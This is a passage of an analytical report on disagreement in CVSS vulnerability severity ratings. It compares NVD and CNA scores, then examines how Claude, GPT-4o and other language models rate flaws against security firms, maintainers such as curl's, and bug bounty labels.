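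The next table totals the counts that Zhang and colleagues published for the 20 largest CNAs, which cover 33,831 of these CVEs, and shows three of the CNAs separately. VulDB runs a vulnerability database, Wordfence specialises in WordPress security, and Intel makes chips.

| Metric | All 20 CNAs differ from the NVD | VulDB | Wordfence | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 5% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
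| User Interaction | 10% | 2% | 45% | 39% |
| Attack Complexity | 11% | 3% | 8% | 50% |
| Scope | 14% | 24% | 6% | 31% |
| Privileges Required | 18% | 49% | 3% | 10% |
| Integrity | 22% | 57% | 10% | 13% |
| Availability | 23% | 61% | 13% | 18% |
| Confidentiality | 26% | 82% | 9% | 17% |

Wordfence and the NVD seem to disagree because they consistently apply different rules. They almost never differ on Attack Vector or Privileges Required, but they differ on User Interaction for nearly half of their shared CVEs. If careless mistakes caused most of the disagreement, each organisation would probably have a similar mix of differences. By contrast, Oracle's 335 CVEs had only five differing metric values in total.

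Zhang and colleagues name Attack Complexity, User Interaction and the three impact metrics as the main points of disagreement. But in the raw counts, Privileges Required and Scope differ more often than Attack Complexity or User Interaction. VulDB also contributes a large share of the total differences, including 45% of those on Confidentiality.

Their regression also shows that when vendors and the NVD disagree, vendors' scores are roughly level with the NVD's on average and higher than those of other kinds of CNA. They report that vendors score about 1.2 points higher than the NVD, but that figure is a coefficient added to a constant of −1.5.

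A model's measured accuracy can depend on whose labels it is tested against. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt CVSS-BERT, a language model that predicts CVSS metrics from a flaw's description, and tested it against each CNA's labels separately. On Wordfence's CVEs, its accuracy for User Interaction was about 40% below the originally reported figure.

### Copied scores and a shrinking supply

Two databases can also agree because one has copied the other. Suppose two sources rate 100 flaws independently and differ on 60. If the second source instead copies the first source's score for 70 of the flaws and rates only the other 30 itself, the two will differ on about 18. Copying would lower measured disagreement from 60% to about 18%, even though the analysts' own judgments are no closer than before.

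In a second analysis, for example, Zhang and colleagues included 27,942 CVEs that only a CNA had scored and counted each as perfect agreement, reasoning that people who download the data will use the score anyway. This lowered the share of CNAs with a median difference of at least 1 from 73% to 48%. The share was 16% for CVEs from February 2025 to March 2026, which they take as a sign of improvement, possibly because of more detailed descriptions.

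Descriptions got longer, but the only later figure published comes from the analysis that counts missing NVD scores as agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, NIST began in June 2025 to skip scoring CVEs that someone else had already scored. This was not a formal policy at the time, and NIST was still scoring some of these CVEs in December, but the change would still have pushed the figure down. NIST said it still checked whether outside scores were reasonable, so a missing score may be a weak endorsement, but it is not a second rating.

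Comparisons with other databases have the same problem. According to RogoLabs' *Methodology*, which describes a comparison of the NVD with GitHub's database of security advisories, many of GitHub's scores come from maintainers or CNAs. The NVD also passes on the CNA's score for CVEs it has not analysed. If both databases copy the same CNA's score, they will agree perfectly even though only one party scored the vulnerability. Small conflicts can also mislead. About 8% of the conflicts RogoLabs found were differences of exactly 0.1, which can arise when two calculators round differently.

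Since April 2026, independent NVD scores have become scarcer. According to The Hacker News (2026), NIST now prioritises CVEs that CISA knows attackers have exploited, those in software used by the federal government, and those in "critical software" as defined by a 2021 executive order. Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, counted 13,441 CVEs published between 15 April and 15 June. NIST had analysed 6,759 of them and given its own CVSS vector to 2,645, or about 20% of those published.

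The remaining labels are also less representative for testing a security judge, because they come mostly from priority software and often from CVEs that arrived without a score. NIST's exception for scores that do not fit the flaw means that disagreements will be overrepresented among new CVEs with two ratings. Counting copied scores as agreement will therefore overstate how often analysts agree, while using only the CVEs with two ratings may understate it. NIST also told the Inspector General's office that it was exploring automated scoring. If it adopts this, researchers who treat NVD scores as human labels could be comparing their judge with another automated system.

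### What better training could fix

Some disagreement comes from definitions, and training could remove part of it. The answer to the stored XSS question is already in FIRST's documents, but about 30% of Wunder and colleagues' participants had never read them, and only a quarter used them while scoring. The documents also define Availability in CVSS as the service continuing to run, but 57% of participants thought it also covered access to data. Courses might well correct such mistakes, but too few participants (11) had taken FIRST's course on version 3.1 for the survey to show this. Experienced people who had read the guidance on Scope still could not apply it, so that metric probably needs a clearer definition.

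Training does not give analysts facts they lack about a vulnerability. CVE-2019-5736 is a flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated "containers". Red Hat rated the attack as complex and the NVD rated it as simple, but both said the attacker needs no privileges. Two analysts who had carried out the attack told Zhang and colleagues that it was simple but required full administrator rights inside the container. The analysts' vector and Red Hat's differ on these two metrics, yet both give a score of 7.7. Zhang and colleagues worked through twelve disagreements with CNAs and the NVD, and nine involved either a description with too little detail or information that the NVD lacked. They picked these cases as illustrations, so the proportion may not hold generally. Better descriptions and access to a working attack would help, and a well-trained analyst could at least state which facts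 they had assumed.

Other differences come from policy. A company whose version of Linux has extra protections switched on by default may reasonably rate a flaw lower than the original developers do. CVE-2024-20509 can be exploited in two ways, one difficult and one easy but less damaging, and CVSS users disagree about which to score. When a description leaves something out, NVD analysts may assume the worst case, while a vendor may know that the worst case is impossible. Training could make analysts within one organisation more consistent, but it might make the gap between organisations more regular without narrowing it, and only a shared rule would close that gap.

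Plain error is the easiest cause of disagreement to reduce, through training and a second reader. One CNA reported that the NVD sometimes scores a flaw from a wrong description because incorrect or incomplete data has reached the CVE system. Inconsistency within a single organisation may also point to mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft CVEs with the same description, weakness type and product. Microsoft gave different vectors within 75 of these groups, and the NVD did so within 62. Some of these differences must be legitimate, because Microsoft reuses standard wording for distinct flaws, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones.

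## Claude's severity ratings compared with those of security firms and maintainers

As independent NVD ratings become scarcer, researchers need other human severity ratings. Anthropic publishes one set. Its Claude AI models rate the severity of each flaw they find, and outside security firms then rate some of those flaws. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic compared the two ratings for 1,868 findings on its public dashboard. The ratings were identical for 88.0% of the findings and within one severity band of each other for 97.9%.

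These findings are not a random sample, and the firms may have known Claude's rating when they chose their own. The maintainers of the affected software have agreed with Claude's ratings much less often than the firms have.

### The 1,868 findings

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 | 56% |
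| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 | 96% |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 | 91% |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 | 79% |
| Total | 189 | 1,222 | 402 | 55 | 1,868 | 88% |

Claude's 97.9% agreement within one band is little evidence that it rates severity well, because a judge that rated every finding "high" would have scored 97.1%. "High" is only one band away from both "critical" and "medium". That judge would have matched the firms' exact ratings on only 65% of the findings, though, so Claude's 88% exact agreement is a real improvement.

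For Cohen's kappa, the row and column totals give a chance agreement of:

(302 × 189 + 1,128 × 1,222 + 404 × 402 + 34 × 55) / 1,868² = 0.458

Kappa is then (0.880 − 0.458) / (1 − 0.458), or about 0.78. The 95% confidence interval is narrow, from about 0.75 to 0.80, because there are so many findings.

Quadratic weighted kappa is lower, at about 0.73. Claude and the firm were one band apart on 186 findings, two bands apart on 22 and three bands apart on 17. Quadratic weighting penalizes these gaps by 1, 4 and 9 points, for a total of 427, or an average of 0.229 across all findings. The average expected by chance is 0.853, so kappa is 1 − 0.229 / 0.853, or about 0.73.

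Weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, is lower than ordinary kappa because of a small number of large disagreements. Single-band gaps make up 83% of the disagreements, but the share would be the same if the two sets of ratings were paired at random, because most ratings are "high". Three-band gaps make up 7.6% of the actual disagreements but only 1.2% of those expected by chance, and each counts nine times as much as a one-band gap. Without the 17 findings with three-band gaps, weighted kappa would be 0.82 and ordinary kappa 0.79.

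In 14 of the 17 cases, Claude rated the vulnerability "critical" and the firm rated it "low". A firm might give a lower rating if, for example, it found that outsiders cannot reach the vulnerable code, but Anthropic does not publish the firms' reasons.

### Too many critical ratings

The firms confirmed 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings (56%) and lowered 110 to high. Across all severity levels, Claude's rating was higher than the firms' in 169 cases and lower in 56.

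Moving every rating down a band to correct for this would be a mistake. Of the 169 ratings that were higher than the firm's, 132 were "critical". Among Claude's ratings below critical, the firms raised 56 and lowered 37. They raised 35 of its medium ratings and lowered two. On average, Claude was less than a tenth of a band above the firms, and moving every rating down a whole band would put 1,079 high ratings that already match below the firms' ratings.

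The effect of the surplus critical ratings depends on how a team uses them. A team that reads the flaws rated critical first will find 170 of the 189 that the firms considered critical (90%) and spend some time on 132 others. If every critical rating triggers an emergency release, nearly half of those releases will be for flaws that the firms considered less serious.

The matrix gives much weaker evidence about low ratings because Claude rated only 34 findings low. The firms rated three of these critical, or 9%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 23%. A team would want a much more precise estimate before closing every "low" finding unread.

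### Two earlier comparisons

Anthropic had published a similar figure in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind much of this work. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports. The contractors' severity rating matched the model's in 89% of cases and was within one band of it in 98%.

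With 198 reports, the 95% interval for exact agreement runs from about 84% to 93%. The reports also covered a limited range of severity. Anthropic first asked another copy of the model whether each report was "real and interesting", to remove valid but minor problems, and then sent only the most severe bugs to human reviewers. If nearly all 198 were rated high or critical, fairly high agreement would be easy to reach. The post gives no table of ratings, so readers cannot calculate kappa.

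Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the agreement held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones. Six weeks later, the agreement looked much weaker. Anthropic's May update reported on 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and that reviewers had since checked. The reviewers found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

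The corresponding figure in the November matrix is 96%. Claude rated 1,430 of those findings high or critical, and the firms also rated 1,373 of them high or critical.

Some of the difference comes from false positives. The denominator of the 62.4% includes 165 findings that were not real. Among the real findings in May, the reviewers confirmed 69% as high or critical. The November matrix should contain few if any false positives, because it covers findings in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists those the company has reported or plans to report.

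Exact agreement on those findings cannot exceed that 69%, because a reviewer who answered "medium" or "low" did not match a rating of "high" or "critical". The 89% from April therefore did not hold for the larger set.

### Which findings get into the matrix

The rise from 69% to 96% could mean that Claude became much better at rating severity. It could also mean that the matrix leaves out many of the findings on which Claude was wrong.

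The published counts support the second explanation, at least in part. By May, reviewers had moved 493 real findings from high or critical down to medium or low. By November, the firms had reviewed more than three times as many findings in total, yet the matrix contains only 57 that they moved down in this way. Most of the 493 must be missing, unless the firms later changed their minds about them. (Anthropic's own staff had checked a small number of the findings in the May figures, and those would not be in the matrix.)

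The reporting process is a likely reason. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers, very close to the 1,868 in the matrix. Anthropic prioritises reporting critical and high-severity findings. According to its dashboard in May, the programme reported only reviewed findings of those two severities. If Claude rated a flaw high and a firm then rated it medium, the flaw would probably have waited longer and might never have reached the ledger. This is an inference, because Anthropic does not publish ratings for confirmed findings it has not yet reported.

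Selection by the firm's rating probably does not explain everything. The matrix also contains 400 findings that both Claude and the firm rated medium or low. If findings the firms rated medium or low were equally likely to be included whatever Claude's rating, those 400 would have to come from at least roughly 3,500 reviewed findings, because at most about 12% of the ones Claude had rated higher were included (57 of at least 493). That is possible, but it would mean a large change in what the firms were reviewing. In May, Claude had rated only about 150 of the 1,900 findings they had reviewed as medium or low.

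Other factors may therefore have contributed. The May figures cover only Mythos Preview, while the November dashboard also includes other Claude models, which may rate severity better. Anthropic may have held back findings where the two ratings conflicted. Firms can also revise their ratings, and the dashboard does not specify whether the matrix uses their first or latest ratings.

The May figures are probably the better guide to a new, unreviewed finding, even though they are older, because they include the findings that the reviewers rejected or downgraded.

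### What the firms knew

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Claude's severity rating is the one it assigned when it first analysed the finding, before any outside review. The security firms' ratings therefore cannot have influenced Claude's. Anthropic does not state whether the firms see Claude's rating before they choose their own, so it could have influenced theirs.

Reviewers may have seen the model's severity rating before giving their own. The May update describes reviewers who "re-assess" an issue's severity, and the April post describes contractors who agreed with the severity "assigned by the model". These phrases suggest that reviewers saw the rating but don't confirm it. Even a firm that never saw it may have been influenced by the model's written report, which the firm had to validate, because such a report normally explains what an attacker could do with the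 flaw.

If the firms did see Claude's ratings, this would mostly have affected close decisions, because an analyst who is unsure whether a flaw is high or medium may keep the existing rating. The firms lowered 14 findings from critical to low, so they were willing to overrule Claude completely, but those cases don't show how they handled borderline ones. Anthropic could test for this effect by hiding Claude's rating and its description of the impact for a random half of new findings, then comparing the firms' agreement with Claude in the two halves.

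There is also no human baseline, because each finding goes to only one of the six firms and nobody knows how often a second firm would have chosen the same band. There is some reason to think that 88% is unusually high for raters working independently. Practitioners in Wunder and colleagues' survey repeated their own severity band only 57% of the time, although the flaws were deliberately difficult and the practitioners, unlike the firms, couldn't run the code. Having two firms rate the same few hundred findings would provide a much better comparison.

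### What the maintainers thought

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, VulnCheck, 2026) examines the findings in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

Garrity does not give the number of findings or a full table, but some limits can be calculated from the two percentages. Claude rated at least 40% of the findings high or critical when the maintainer rated them medium or low. The maintainers confirmed at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings, and that maximum assumes Claude also gave a high or critical rating to every flaw that they did. In the November matrix, the firms confirmed 96% of such ratings.

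The two groups rated different findings, so the gap between 56% and 96% does not directly measure how much firms and maintainers disagree. Maintainers usually give their ratings in published security advisories. Those who decide that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability have no reason to publish one, so some of the strongest disagreements are probably missing from Garrity's figures. Maintainers also have their own reasons to prefer a lower rating.

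Anthropic attributes the differences to project-specific severity rules, which may lead one maintainer to call a flaw critical when another would call it low. Claude rates a flaw without access to any such rules and before the maintainer has commented on it. According to Anthropic, the firms take this context into account, so their ratings tend to be lower.

This explanation is plausible for the critical ratings, but it does not fit the rest of the matrix well. If missing context generally made Claude's ratings too high, the firms should have lowered more of its medium ratings than they raised, but they raised more than they lowered. The explanation also does not account for why the maintainers' ratings were so much lower than Claude's. The firms supposedly knew the same rules as the maintainers, yet they nearly always kept Claude's high and critical ratings within those two bands. Selection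 could account for both patterns, because a flaw that a firm raises from medium to high becomes more likely to be reported.

VulnCheck's main complaint is that outsiders can't investigate why the ratings differ. In June, Garrity (2026) pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger gives severity ratings from three parties but no CVSS vectors, and that Anthropic never names CVSS as the basis for the ratings. Claude, the firms and the maintainers may have used different methods. Anthropic's glossary defines severity only as the assessor's "rating of impact". But the titles of two published findings quote CVSS scores, 9.1 for a flaw in the publishing software Ghost and 9.8 for one in the chat platform Rocket.Chat, so someone used CVSS at least occasionally.

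The criticism is fair. If the vectors were public, readers could see whether Claude tends to underestimate how difficult an attack is, overestimate the damage, or assume that attackers start with more access than they have. Each error would need a different correction. If one rater used CVSS while another used a project's own scale, some disagreement would remain even if both understood the flaw in the same way. Garrity also suspects that Claude rated severity from a generic prompt that no severity expert had worked on, but offers no direct evidence.

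Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree about a flaw's severity. The policy allows exceptions, for example when there is credible evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

### The curl findings

Curl is a widely used program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written publicly about several batches of findings from Anthropic's models, and his accounts show how such disagreements look to a maintainer.

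*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the project a report in May. The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives, because the documentation already described the behaviour. The team classed the last as "just a bug".

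The same report described about twenty other problems that the model had not classified as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any false positives among them. So the model was good at finding bugs but much worse at identifying which were vulnerabilities.

Garrity cites this case as a reason to doubt Anthropic's true-positive rate, which was then 91.4%. But five findings from one project can't refute a rate based on many projects. curl is also unusual because developers and earlier AI tools had already searched its code intensively. Few obvious vulnerabilities were left, so doubtful cases probably made up more of the report than they would elsewhere.

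Stenberg writes that in September Luna Tong of Anthropic found a high-severity flaw in curl with OSS Scanner, the company's scanning service for open-source projects. When curl uploads data over HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol, a malicious server could make it use memory it had already released, and possibly run the attacker's code. curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The team had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021.

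curl rated this one high instead of critical because an attack would need many conditions to be met at once. The victim has to upload a file of roughly the right size to the attacker's server, for instance, and the attacker has to predict how the victim's program arranges its memory. Stenberg expects that most attempts would only cause a crash. These are judgements about how likely an attack is to work in practice, and an analyst who looked mainly at the worst possible outcome could reasonably have chosen "critical". Stenberg does not report what severity Claude gave the flaw.

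The largest batch of reports came from OSS Scanner, a free service that uses Mythos and other Claude models and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). A curl maintainer signed the project up in late October, and the first email arrived on 5 November. It listed 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 rated low (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

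curl confirmed five of them, all as low. These were the one rated medium and four of the others. It classed 36 as just bugs and decided that three were not even bugs. It called the last one completely wrong, because the suggested patch would have replaced correct code with code containing the very vulnerability that the report warned about.

None of the 45 had an inflated rating of high or critical. The disagreement was almost entirely about whether a flaw was a vulnerability. Anthropic's matrix cannot show that kind of disagreement because it has no column for "not a vulnerability".

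The success rate for the same batch also depends on the standard used. Anthropic counts every real bug as a true positive, so as many as 41 of the 45 findings (91%) might qualify under its standard, while five (11%) qualified under curl's. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the curl results to question Anthropic's newer true-positive rate of 94.2%. It also notes that Anthropic had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. The duplicates are weak evidence against the rate, since two reports of the same bug can both be correct. The curl results more strongly suggest that the rate is a poor predictor of how many findings a maintainer will accept as vulnerabilities.

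curl's verdicts are not a fixed standard either. The project had recently decided to require more of a flaw before calling it a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have accepted more of the 45 a year earlier. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that the maintainers were overloaded with reports, and that he wanted to refuse more of those describing problems that would never hurt a real user. The verdicts can change as well. On 9 November, VulnCheck counted six confirmed vulnerabilities among the 34 reports that curl had published by then, one more than Stenberg counted among all 45 nine days later.

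Other people who report flaws to curl make similar mistakes. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate the severity of a problem. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that AI tools are bad at separating bugs from vulnerabilities and at judging severity, but that human reporters are too. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl described mere bugs, compared with 80% of the November batch.

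That 43% isn't a purely human baseline, because Stenberg says AI had some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months. A person had usually decided those reports were worth sending, whereas the 45 came from an automated scan. Some of the difference may come from people discarding weak findings before reporting them, and some from curl's stricter definition of "low".

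## Scoring bug bounty reports: why models rate severity too high

Companies with bug bounty programmes pay outside researchers for the flaws they find, and usually pay more for severe ones, so researchers have a reason to describe the worst that could happen. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested how well language models rate the severity of these reports. At best, the models chose the right severity level for half of the reports, and when they were wrong, they usually rated the severity too high.

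### 240 reports from Huntr

Huntr is a bug bounty platform for AI and machine-learning software. Its published reports include the CVSS vector that the vendor and the researcher agreed on. Feng and colleagues selected 240 reports, keeping the original mix of severity levels and main types of flaw. According to the agreed vectors, 43 of the flaws were critical, 77 high, 94 medium and 25 low, and one scored zero.

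The study tested eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Four were small enough to run on a vendor's own computers, which helps vendors that don't want to send details of an unpatched flaw to another company. The simplest prompt asked only for a score. The other three prompts added steps for reasoning through the metrics, a worked example, or both.

GPT-4o and the larger Llama did best, each assigning the correct severity level to 119 of 240 reports (49.58%). Answering "medium" every time would have been right for 94 reports (39.17%). An older method based only on which words and word pairs appear in a report reached 42.92%. With 240 reports, the 95% interval for an accuracy near 50% extends about six points either side, so the best models were only slightly ahead of the older method.

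The prompt made little difference to the large models. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 44.58% and 49.58%. Small models gained more from a worked example, mostly because it stopped them from giving unusable answers. Without one, the smaller Llama refused to rate 70 of the reports, and Mistral-7B answered a different question 116 times.

Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the four small models on 4,041 other bug bounty reports. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, then got the severity level right on 56.25% of the 240 test reports. But the researchers had chosen the training settings that worked best on those same 240 reports, so its accuracy on new reports would probably be lower.

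Every combination of model and prompt gave at least 45.4% of the reports too high a score, and the worst did so for 91.0%. One combination's errors were roughly balanced, though. It gave 47.9% of the reports too low a score, so it can't have given more than 52.1% too high a score.

The models had the most trouble with low-severity reports. When the prompt included a worked example but no reasoning steps, no model correctly identified more than one of the 25 as low severity. Some overrating is unavoidable, because almost any mistake about a low-severity flaw is an overestimate. But the models also seldom used the "low" label, and none gave it to more than ten reports. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible attack is enough to justify a high rating, while a low rating requires the judge to conclude that nothing worse is possible. Reports rarely contain enough information to support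 that conclusion.

### Three ways to overrate a flaw

To find out why the scores were too high, Feng and colleagues examined the models' explanations for four reports, three chosen at random and the one that scored zero. They found three recurring mistakes, but four reports were too few to measure how much each mistake contributed to the errors across all 240.

Models often treated a possible consequence as if the attacker had already achieved it. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files outside the intended folder and could, for example, be used to plant a key for remote login. The agreed vector had no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw itself did not disclose any data. Yet every model that gave a usable rating chose a high loss. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, overwriting files would let the attacker run code, which would then expose data. This kind of mistake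 can raise the severity level from high to critical. For a flaw that anyone can exploit over a network without help, a high loss of integrity alone scores 7.5, and adding a high loss of confidentiality raises the score to 9.1.

Models also treated severe damage as a sign of changed scope, even when the harm stayed under one security authority. Feng and colleagues used an example from the CVSS specification, in which a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. The scope is unchanged because Word and those files are under the same authority, but all eight models rated it "changed". For a flaw that requires an ordinary user account and gives the attacker full control, this mistake raises the score from 8.8 to 9.9.

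Models can also make Scope errors that lower the score. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose models on 72 reports of stored cross-site scripting. The official CVSS examples treat the scope of these flaws as changed, because the attacker's code is stored on a server but runs in a visitor's browser. The best model got only 11 of the 72 right without worked examples, and 59 with them. The models therefore seem not to know how to apply the Scope rule, which many human analysts also find difficult.

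The third mistake was to assume the worst when information was missing. A report about a software library, for instance, may not specify whether an outsider can reach the vulnerable function, because that depends on the programs that use the library. Models often wrote that a report was incomplete and then gave it a higher rating. GPT-4o described this as caution.

This may not always be a mistake. The NVD fills gaps in the available information with the worst case, and will give a flaw 10.0 if the vendor publishes no details, although Feng and colleagues argue that CVSS treats missing information as unknown. Every base score assumes a reasonable worst case, and this applies to libraries too. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says analysts should assume the worst reasonable way of using the library and record that assumption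 where possible. A model that assumes an attacker can reach a library function over a network may therefore be following the rules. Assuming the worst case could also make its scores agree with NVD labels but not with Huntr's.

### The e-mail-change report

Feng and colleagues tested whether rewriting reports in a fixed structure would prevent these mistakes. They used four reports, including one about software that let users change an account's e-mail address without entering the password.

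Claude Opus 5.5, a current frontier model, first received the original report, the CVSS specification and a Python interpreter. It inferred that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account, although the reporter had never claimed this. It therefore rated the losses of confidentiality and integrity as high, which gave a score of 6.1.

Another model then rewrote the report under fixed headings without seeing the published ratings. The headings cover:

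- the affected component and who controls it
- how an attacker reaches it, and under what conditions
- what the attacker directly gains, and what the demonstration actually showed
- further consequences that the reporter claims, which do not count towards the score
- facts that the report does not establish
- a summary of the evidence without any attack code

Given this version, Opus 5.5 still mentioned a possible takeover but rated both losses as low, and the score fell to 4.2. Changing only those two ratings would have lowered the score to about 3.5, so the model must also have rated at least one other metric more severely than before. The result also depended on the wording of the rewrite. In an earlier attempt, the rewriting model had added that the reporter did not claim a takeover, and the score was 2.4.

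Whether the structured version made the rating more accurate depends on which published score is right. Huntr's score, agreed between the vendor and the reporter, was 8.1, while the NVD gave the flaw 3.5. The structured version lowered the model's score from 6.1 to 4.2, which moved it closer to the NVD's score and further from Huntr's. Both of the model's scores are medium, whereas Huntr's is high and the NVD's is low.

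Huntr's score of 8.1 includes the takeover, so the vendor had accepted the reasoning that Feng and colleagues treat as the model's mistake. In its user guide, FIRST tells analysts to compare the attacker's privileges before and after the attack. But as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, CVSS doesn't define how far to follow a chain of consequences, so an analyst could reasonably count a takeover that requires only an ordinary password reset.

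Judges can also stop too early. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model without tools, gave the structured version of the file-overwriting report only 4.0, because the demonstration had created a new file rather than overwriting an existing one.

On another report, about a software library, Opus 5.5 lowered its score from 9.8 to 7.8 because the structured version described a local program calling the vulnerable function. The published scores were 9.4 and 9.8, so the new score was further from both. The test is therefore weak evidence that structured reports make ratings more accurate. The structured reports did make ratings easier to check, because Feng and colleagues could trace each change in Opus 5.5's scores to something under a particular heading.

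The models also marked more metrics as undetermined, which the prompt allowed, when the reports were structured. Haiku 5.5 did this for 10 of the 32 metrics in the original reports and 26 of the 32 in the structured ones. This is more honest than guessing, but it leaves most of the work to an analyst. In this test, a model filled in the headings, but reporters who earn more for severe flaws might use the same headings to exaggerate in more detail.

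In the larger test, the vendor and the reporter negotiated the Huntr labels, and they may have had opposite interests in the result. No independent analysts rated the 240 reports, so there is no human baseline. Analysts often disagree even with their own earlier ratings, so some of the models' "errors" on Huntr may be ordinary disagreement.

The eight models are also old and well behind current ones, so the test cannot show how current models would perform. Feng and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the more capable models in their test were not consistently more accurate. In their small follow-up, Opus 5.5 made no arithmetic mistakes, and a current frontier model answered the Word question correctly, although it may have remembered the example from the specification.

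### Why 79% of metrics is not 79% of scores

Models seem to do much better in *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models the official descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs and asked for the eight CVSS metrics but not for a score. It left out the CVE identifiers because the models had used them in a trial to recall the published vectors. On average, GPT-5 chose the right value for 79.0% of the metrics and GPT-4o for 73.0%, which suggests that newer models do help.

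| Metric | Always choosing the most common value | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% |
| Attack Vector | 72.7% | 88.0% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% |
| User Interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% |
| Privileges Required | 49.5% | 71.6% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% |
| Average | 57.4% | 79.0% |

GPT-5 scored 84.7% on Attack Complexity, less than one point better than always answering "low". Its 78.1% on Integrity is much more impressive, because no single value is very common for that metric.

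These figures are not comparable with the 49.58% from Huntr, which is the share of correct severity levels. An average of 79% still means about 1.7 wrong metrics per flaw. If the mistakes were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight metrics right for only about 15% of flaws:

0.847 × 0.880 × 0.767 × 0.890 × 0.716 × 0.761 × 0.680 × 0.781 ≈ 0.15

Mistakes tend to cluster on difficult flaws, so more vectors are completely correct than this calculation suggests. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) trained a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on NVD ratings of CVEs from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 CVEs from 2024. It got 87.9% of the metrics right and 48.8% of the vectors completely right, compared with about 36% if its mistakes had been independent. It chose the right severity level more often, for 69.9% of the CVEs,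 because a vector with a mistake can still produce a score in the right band.

Often, though, one wrong metric is enough to change the severity level. CVE-2024-0003 is a flaw in a storage product that lets a "malicious user" create a privileged account through a remote administrative service. The NVD scored it 7.2, on the basis that the attacker must already have high privileges. The model rated the flaw as requiring no privileges, which raised the score to 9.8. Their ratings matched on the other seven metrics. Privileges Required was the wrong metric in 38% of the cases where the model got only one wrong.

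The fine-tuned model also rated severity too high, by 0.33 points on average. It rated 7,568 CVEs critical, compared with the NVD's 4,800, and rated only 11.4% of the low-severity ones as low. CVE descriptions are short and mostly factual, so persuasive writing by bounty hunters cannot be the only cause of high ratings. When a description left out the conditions that limit an attack, the model tended to give the usual rating for that type of flaw. For example, one CVE described a memory error that might crash RoboDK, a robot-programming tool. The NVD scored it 3.3, but the model gave it 7.8, as if the attacker could also read and alter data.

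Combining several models' answers does not help much, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. In Jafarikhah and colleagues' test, all six models were wrong about Availability for 28.7% of the CVEs. Training classifiers to combine the six models' answers raised average accuracy only from 78.6% to 79.5%. The researchers blame missing or ambiguous information in the CVE descriptions. Some of the published ratings may also be wrong, which would make every model look wrong.

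### Leaving the arithmetic to a formula

Some errors on the Huntr reports were mistakes in calculating the score. DeepSeek-R1 and the larger Llama both produced a vector that scores 10.0, then gave the score as 9.8. Llama had used a numerical weight for Scope, which has none. Feng and colleagues recommend that the model choose only the metrics and an ordinary program calculate the score. This removes arithmetic mistakes with little extra work, but the score can still be wrong if the model chooses the wrong metrics.

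Dixit and colleagues tested this remedy on 2,000 CVEs. They asked Phi-3.5-mini, before any fine-tuning, for a vector, a score and a severity level. The score matched the vector in only 3.4% of answers. Calculating the level from the vector raised the share of correct levels from 20.8% to 43.5%, still below the 47.5% that always answering "medium" would have achieved. The average error in the score, however, grew from 1.58 to 2.08 points.

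Both results are possible because the model's labels, vectors and written scores contradicted each other. The model labelled 62.4% of the CVEs critical, but only 3.4% were critical when scored from its vectors. The NVD rated 13.3% critical. The vectors therefore gave better severity levels than the labels, but the model's written scores were closer to the NVD's than the calculated ones. A team that switches to calculated scores would need to measure the judge's agreement with analysts again, because a judge that used to rate flaws too high may now rate them too low.

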